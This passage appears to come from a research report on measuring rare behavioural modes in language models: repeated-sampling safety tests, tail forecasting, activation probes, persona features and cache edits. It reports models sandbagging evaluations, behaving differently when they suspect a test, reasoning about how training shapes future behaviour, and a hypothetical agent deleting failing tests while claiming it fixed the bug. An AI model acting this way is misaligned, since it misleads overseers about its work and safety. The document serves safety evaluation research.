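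A word-based classifier is also a weak baseline. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning beat such a classifier by 0.118. Across questions, however, they did not beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text, because some questions are harder than others and any model that reads the text well can use that to predict failure. A signal did remain between two answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for a behavioural mode. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds the useful rule that a probe is credited with reading the activations only if it meets a defined margin.

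Sion (November 2026), in *Before the Choice*, argues that a readable signal can have several causes. Suppose a probe recovers a path that a model could have taken through a maze but didn't. The model may have worked out that path, or its activations may only reflect the maze's description, from which the probe has learned to reconstruct the path. The probe can also infer the path by elimination from the model's choice. Even if the model worked out the path, it may not have used it. Sion adds that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to find it.

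Sion's own results show the difficulty. A preregistered probe for unchosen paths was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs of mazes, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice. In a later test designed to block reconstruction by elimination, accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

Activations can also contain information about outcomes that never happen. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed activations into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes shared, which avoided the need for trained probes. They found that models keep information about correct continuations the models don't use. A signal for "delete the test" could therefore appear in a run where the agent fixes the bug instead.

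Truncate-and-resample provides a check on any probe, because once the prefix is fixed, the outcome depends only on later random draws and no probe can predict it better than the return rate does. In the example, no probe at token 140 could show that this run would end in deletion, because 95% of the continuations from the same activations end differently. If a probe seems to predict the mode before the critical window, it may be detecting the prompt's difficulty, or the evaluator may have let later text into the data. A probe for a latent state is informative only between the fork and the visible behaviour.

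### Persona features

The best evidence that one internal feature can control many behaviours comes from research on emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad advice or insecure code. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each.

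The feature with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. Its average activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. That average rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

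The feature meets two of the criteria, since it links unrelated behaviours and changing it changes them. But it doesn't control all bad behaviour by itself. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Nine other features also affected misalignment.

More importantly, these comparisons are between models. If a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers in some runs and normal answers in others, the feature might be equally active in both, and the difference might be due to chance. To connect the feature to a behavioural mode, an evaluator would have to run the same prompt repeatedly, measure the feature shortly after the fork, and check whether it is more active in the runs that later turn out misaligned. Wang and colleagues also note that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they already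 knew what behaviour to look for and a grader could detect it without extensive sampling.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger word and 500 harmless answers to prompts without it. Each model then expressed the malicious character strongly when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal otherwise. In related experiments, a character learned from questions in one field, such as health, also appeared in answers about careers and car maintenance. So one learned disposition can link behaviours across topics and stay dormant until something activates it. Here the prompt activated it, and the experiments don't show whether a sampled token could do the same.

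### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation of how a sampled token could do this. It proposes that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people who write it and appear in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

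On this account, the text so far is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If an answer to a harmful request happens to open with "Sure", the model assigns a high probability to the Assistant complying and continues accordingly. The odds formula applies here too, with characters in place of modes. An unlikely opening can move a run from one character to another, which would then affect everything that follows, including behaviours unrelated to the opening.

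Marks and colleagues' best evidence is that emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code largely disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for such code. The code is the same in both cases, but writing it on request isn't a sign of bad character. A theory in which models only learn to copy the code would not predict the difference in results.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. No plausible character behaves like that, although they suspect it came from a failed attempt to combine conflicting traits. They also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that arise later. If so, researchers would mostly find evidence that favours the theory.

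### Separating a latent state from a branch in the text

A simpler explanation is that a mode is only a branch in the text. Once an agent has written that a test must be outdated, any competent continuation of that text would include deleting the test. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly argues that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a model's output to the next.

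Experiments that change the text can't show whether the answer depends on the text of the reasoning or on the activations that accompany it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length about a different question. The probability of the original answer fell in every model tested, so the content of the reasoning matters, not just the time it gives the model to compute. But changing the text also changes the activations, so the fall is consistent with both explanations.

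The two explanations predict different results when the activations change but the text stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment of this kind. As a model writes, it stores some of its activations for each token in a cache, which it uses when processing later tokens. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. Without changing the transcript, they then edited the cache at the model's own past tokens, moving the stored values by about 15% along a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters.

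They asked the model "who are you?" ten times with each version of the cache. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original cache and a language model all ten times with the edited one. On 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety, a judge scored the answers from 0 for the ordinary assistant to 9 for the conscious character. The average fell from 5.5 with the original cache to 2.1 with the edited one.

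This is direct evidence that the cached activations carry the character forward and affect several answers at once. A simple version of the branch view, in which only the transcript matters, doesn't predict it. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model. In their other experiment, while the model was reading the user's messages, its position along the same direction hardly depended on which character had been answering. This complicates the idea of a persistent state. The character seems to lapse during the user's turns and return when the model writes again, partly because the model reads its own earlier activations.

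A defender of the branch view could reply that the edit only made the model misread its own past words. Controls can test that reply. In the coding example, the evaluator would take the run at token 145, just past the fork, and estimate a "deletion" direction from other runs. The two views then make different predictions:

| Experiment | Only a branch in the text | A latent state as well |
|---|---|---|
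| Edit the cache against the deletion direction | Deletion becomes rarer only if the agent also misreports what it wrote | Deletion becomes rarer, and the agent still reports its words correctly |
| Make an edit of the same size in a random direction | Similar effect | Little effect |
| Make the opposite edit in a run without the phrase | Little effect | Deletion becomes common |
| Measure unrelated behaviours after the edit | No consistent change | They shift towards the pattern seen in other deletion runs |

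The evaluator should estimate the direction from runs on other tasks, because a direction that works only for this test might represent only "this test is outdated". Results may also be mixed. An edit might work for 50 tokens after the fork and then fail, just as steering stopped working in Zur and colleagues' example once the decisive word was in the text. That would suggest the state matters only until the text it has produced is enough to keep the run in the mode.

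## What distinct modes mean for safety evaluation

Two models with the same failure rate can need different fixes. Suppose a coding agent takes 20 actions in each run, and 1% of all its actions are harmful. The harmful actions could be spread evenly over all runs. They could all come from one task in every hundred, where everything the agent does is harmful. Or they could come from a persistent mode that occurs in one run in a hundred on every task and makes all the actions in that run harmful.

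| | Spread evenly | A few tasks | One persistent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a harmful action | 18.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful actions in such a run | usually 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a rerun of the same task also goes wrong | 18.2% | 100% | 1% |
| Harmful runs caught by checking the first three actions | 16% | 100% | 100% |

If harmful actions are spread evenly, the developer has to check every action or retrain the model, because early checks and reruns don't help much. If they come from a few tasks, the developer can withdraw those tasks until the model is fixed. While those tasks remain available, the overall rate of harm depends on how often users request them. If they make up 5% of real requests instead of 1%, 5% of actions will be harmful.

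The best response to a persistent mode is to check for it early, stop the run if it appears, and start a new one, which will probably be fine. Asking the agent to review its own work in the same run is a poor safeguard, since the review may happen in the same mode. A persistent mode is also easy to exploit, because anyone who wants the harmful behaviour can rerun any task and have a 63% chance of getting it within 100 tries.

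### From a mode weight to a number of incidents

A 0.1% mode in a million requests is about 1,000 runs. At a million requests a day, that is one every 86 seconds.

If the weight is exactly 0.1% and runs are independent, the total in a million runs would rarely fall outside 940 to 1,060. Uncertainty about the weight matters far more. An evaluator who saw the mode in 3 of 3,000 runs would estimate 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.02% to 0.29%, or 200 to 2,900 runs per million.

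Evaluators also have to consider severity alongside the count, because a thousand rude answers are a nuisance but a thousand deleted databases would probably be a reason to withdraw the product.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Many safety benchmarks take only one to three answers per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared this practice with repeating each prompt many times, sometimes at a higher sampling temperature. The method's name comes from reliability engineering, where engineers use heat or high voltage to make faults in electronics appear sooner.

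Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. The shallow test took three answers per prompt at temperature 0. Each answer scored 1 point if a judge labelled it safe, 0.5 if it failed to refuse a harmful request clearly, and 0 if it was harmful or incoherent. The deep test took 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and counted any score below 1 as a failure.

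GPT-OSS and Gemma looked almost equally safe in the shallow test, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978. In the deep test at temperature 0, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. How far apart they are depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failures per 100,000 requests | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
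| All of these and incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

The judge was instructed to fail any answer to a harmful request that didn't explicitly refuse, even if its content was safe. The first row is therefore the relevant one for a developer who is happy for the model to change the subject politely.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models. But the number of answers per prompt can't explain the whole gap between Gemma's shallow and deep scores. An average over three answers is noisier than an average over 100, but it isn't systematically higher. Applying the shallow test's scoring to Gemma's deep-test answers gives 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.876, well below the shallow test's 0.978. With about 270 independent answers in the shallow test, chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. Something else probably changed between the two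 tests, such as the scoring or the serving system.

Deeper sampling reduces the number of prompts that look perfectly safe. A companion study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), used the same four models and about 225 prompts. In its shallow test, which sampled three answers per prompt from each model, 14.4% of answers failed, but 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. We would expect only about 65% if each model's failures were spread evenly over its prompts. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain prompts, several of which failed all three times.

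For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled after 20 to 50 answers. That is enough to measure a common failure, but a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including a mode that occurs in 1% of answers.

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably speed up the search for failures. The companion study reports that failures become more common at higher temperatures. In the 90-prompt study, however, the failure rates of three of the models hardly changed, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent answers. The rate may have fallen because always choosing the most likely token can leave a model stuck repeating text.

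Sampling many answers per prompt is cheap when the answers are short, but long agent runs cost far more. Broadwater estimates that 50 short answers to each of 225 prompts would cost $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

No affordable test will reliably detect a behaviour that appears once in ten million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, therefore tried to predict such behaviours from small tests. They use a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is a mode, this probability is the mode's weight on that query.

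The forecast concentrates on the riskiest queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S(ψ) to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

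The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the few shapes that the far tails of most distributions approach. Jones and colleagues assume one of these shapes, the Gumbel, which implies that ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. Then ln p has gone from −9.2 to −6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives the last three forecasts:

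| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would find that the worst one produces the behaviour in one answer in 1,000, but should expect at least one query among a million to produce it in about one answer in 18.

Low probabilities also add up. If each of a hundred thousand queries has a 0.003% chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will, even though none looks dangerous on its own.

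To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 queries, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

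Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a model can compute without generating answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word, and the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, again with smaller errors than the simpler method.

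The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers break this assumption, and so do users who find new uses for the model. The fit also uses only ten queries, so a different test sample could give a noticeably different line. If the evaluator estimates p by sampling, at least ten queries must have produced the behaviour, because the score is undefined when p is zero.

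Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line to a million times as many. Like the beta-binomial forecasts of clean prompts, such a forecast depends on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed.

### How context can raise a mode's weight

Users supply far more varied contexts than evaluators do, and a mode's weight can change greatly with the context. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, some prompt can bring out a bad behaviour almost completely, however rare the behaviour is without that prompt.

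In the Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, the model's output distribution is a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ with weight α and a well-behaved component P₊ with weight 1 − α. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a context s multiplies the odds of the bad component by P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Text that the bad component is more likely to produce therefore raises that component's weight. Suppose each sentence of such text raises the log of the odds by at least β on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt with the following number of sentences is enough:

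(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, a component with a weight of 0.1% needs 5.3 sentences. A component a thousand times rarer, with a weight of one in a million, needs 8.8, only three and a half more.

Some common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't remove the problem. A protective system prompt increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies make the good component more likely again. Sampling n answers and keeping the best one adds only (ln n)/β sentences to the required length.

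The theorem requires a bad component that behaves badly after any prompt and whose text remains distinguishable from the good component's, so it doesn't cover every behaviour with a non-zero probability, as people sometimes summarise it. If harmful actions result from an independent random draw at the last moment, earlier text is no more typical of them than of harmless actions, and by Bayes' rule context can't make them more likely. A persistent mode that affects many behaviours comes much closer to meeting the conditions, so it should worry an evaluator more than scattered errors with the same overall rate.

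Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, with traits such as disagreeableness. To stand in for the bad component, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the unwanted trait. Text sampled from the copy shifted the original model's behaviour after about three sentences, as the theory predicted. The experiment supports the predicted pattern more than the claim that the model is a mixture, because the fine-tuned copy isn't a real component of the original model.

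### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it classifies a run as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 2% of the runs it classifies as real work. If it classifies 95% of the evaluator's runs as tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.2%. If it classifies 10% of real work as tests, the rate in deployment will be about 1.8%, roughly nine times as high. More test runs would make the evaluator's estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

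OpenAI has reported that, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, some models reasoned so elaborately about the purpose of their tasks that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in an alignment evaluation. Suspecting an evaluation can also make a model look less safe. For example, a model might correctly recognise an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that obeying every instruction earns the reward, and so comply with a dangerous request it should have refused.

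Models can also change their behaviour because of what a test result might lead to. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in evaluations to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in the system prompt significantly affected how often the model was deceptive, so a rate measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

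In a more recent example, Apollo researchers Højmark and Newman (October 2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that, during standard behavioural tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will shape future models. For instance, it may consider that developers could train on its output and that a misaligned action now would make similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, in environments that never mention training.

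In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of how the model would behave once deployed. Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and they want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.

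An evaluator who scored only the agent's actions could miss this behaviour, because it appears in the reasoning text. To study it as a behavioural mode, the evaluator would run the agent in the same environment many times, label the reasoning in each run and check whether the actions also differ between runs with and without the behaviour. If it appeared in 0.5% of runs, collecting 50 examples would take about 10,000 runs.

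To measure how suspicion of a test affects behaviour, an evaluator can randomly assign runs to two versions of a task. One version has obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names, and the other looks like real work. About 760 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a mode's share of runs from 1% to 3%. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't is less reliable, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

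### How much a misalignment rate proves

Even a clearly measured rate can mislead people about its cause. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, such as deception and self-preservation, often claims more than its evidence supports. One of the paper's experiments concerns emergent misalignment.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless examples instead of harmful ones. They used two datasets separately: 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and 200 correct answers with an incongruous theme of excrement. They then sampled 150 answers to each of eight standard questions from each resulting model and applied the same cut-offs as Saxena (alignment below 30, coherence above 50). Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.88%) counted as misaligned after training on the unpopular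 tastes, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on the excrement-themed answers.

An earlier study reported 4.01% for a model fine-tuned on deliberately misaligned code. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that harmful content in the training data caused the misalignment. Any unusual training might damage a model's safeguards or its general abilities. Almost a quarter of the 1,200 answers in the experiment on tastes were too incoherent to count, which fits that explanation.

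The rates also depended heavily on the scoring. The same answers from the model trained on tastes gave rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. For a model trained on legal data, the rate was 42.0% if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted and 26.9% if it didn't. With expected scores, which rarely fall exactly on a round number, the rate was 32.7% either way.

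Gupta and colleagues separate evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence that it has harmful effects, and evidence of what causes it. A mode weight is evidence that a behaviour occurs. Claims about a latent state or an intention require the kind of intervention used in tracing.

They also consider the objection that waiting for strong evidence can be reckless when missing a real danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm. Calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, for example. They answer that evidence of the behaviour alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and incident reporting, as long as researchers don't describe uncertain findings as settled.

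A rare harmful mode seems to matter for safety whatever its cause. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice is harmed just as much if the advice came from damaged safeguards as if it came from a malicious persona. Harmless training can produce such answers, which is itself a safety problem because many companies fine-tune models on unusual but innocent data. Doubt about whether a mode is real isn't a good reason to ignore it. If there is only a 30% chance that an apparent 0.1% mode is more than judge error, the expected number of harmful runs in a million requests is still 300.

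The cause does matter when choosing a fix. If general damage from fine-tuning is responsible, removing harmful examples from the training data won't help.

### A model report

A useful report gives readers enough detail to estimate the risk in their own setting. In an invented example, an evaluator screened 200 coding tasks with five runs each, then collected 500 fresh runs for each of the six most suspicious tasks.

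| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug |
| Mode weight | 25 of 500 runs on one task, or 5.0% (95% interval 3.3% to 7.3%); 0 of 500 on each of the other five (upper bound 0.6% each) |
| Severity within the mode | In 20 of the 25 runs, the agent also said that it had fixed the bug; in the other five, it disclosed the deletion |
| Settings | Model version, dates, system prompt, tools, temperature 1, no top-p limit, default reasoning effort |
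| Scoring | Judge version and prompt, the exact rule for counting a deletion, and a person's review of all 25 runs |
| Artifact checks passed | A second judge agreed on all 25 runs; the rate was similar across hours, sessions and two endpoints |
| Artifact checks not done | No local copy of the model was available |
| Suspicion of a test | The reasoning mentioned a test of the agent in 40 of the 500 runs, including 2 of the 25 deletions |
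| Evidence about the cause | Resampling found a jump in the deletion rate after the agent called the test outdated; no access to activations |
| Smallest mode the design could find | 0.6% on the six tasks with 500 runs; 45% on the 194 tasks with five runs |

The severity entry matters because an agent that hides a deletion does more damage than one that admits it. The mode contains only 25 runs, so the 95% interval for the share that hide the deletion is wide, roughly 59% to 93%.

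The smallest mode in the last row is given as the lowest weight at which the design had a 95% chance of detecting the behaviour at least once. This assumes that the judge recognises every deletion. If it catches only 90% of them, the lowest weight rises from 0.6% to about 0.66%.

The 45% figure changes how a reader should interpret the result. Five runs have only a 23% chance of showing a mode that occurs in 5% of runs, so the screening would miss, on average, more than three such tasks for every one it caught. The evaluator can conclude that at least one task has the problem, but not that the other 194 are safe.

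To estimate the number of incidents from the weight, a developer also has to know how common the task is. If one request in 1,000 resembles the task, a million requests would lead to about 50 deletions, or 33 to 73 using the interval for the weight. If the developer knows only that the share is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the estimate ranges from 5 to 500, and the developer should study what users ask for before paying for more runs.
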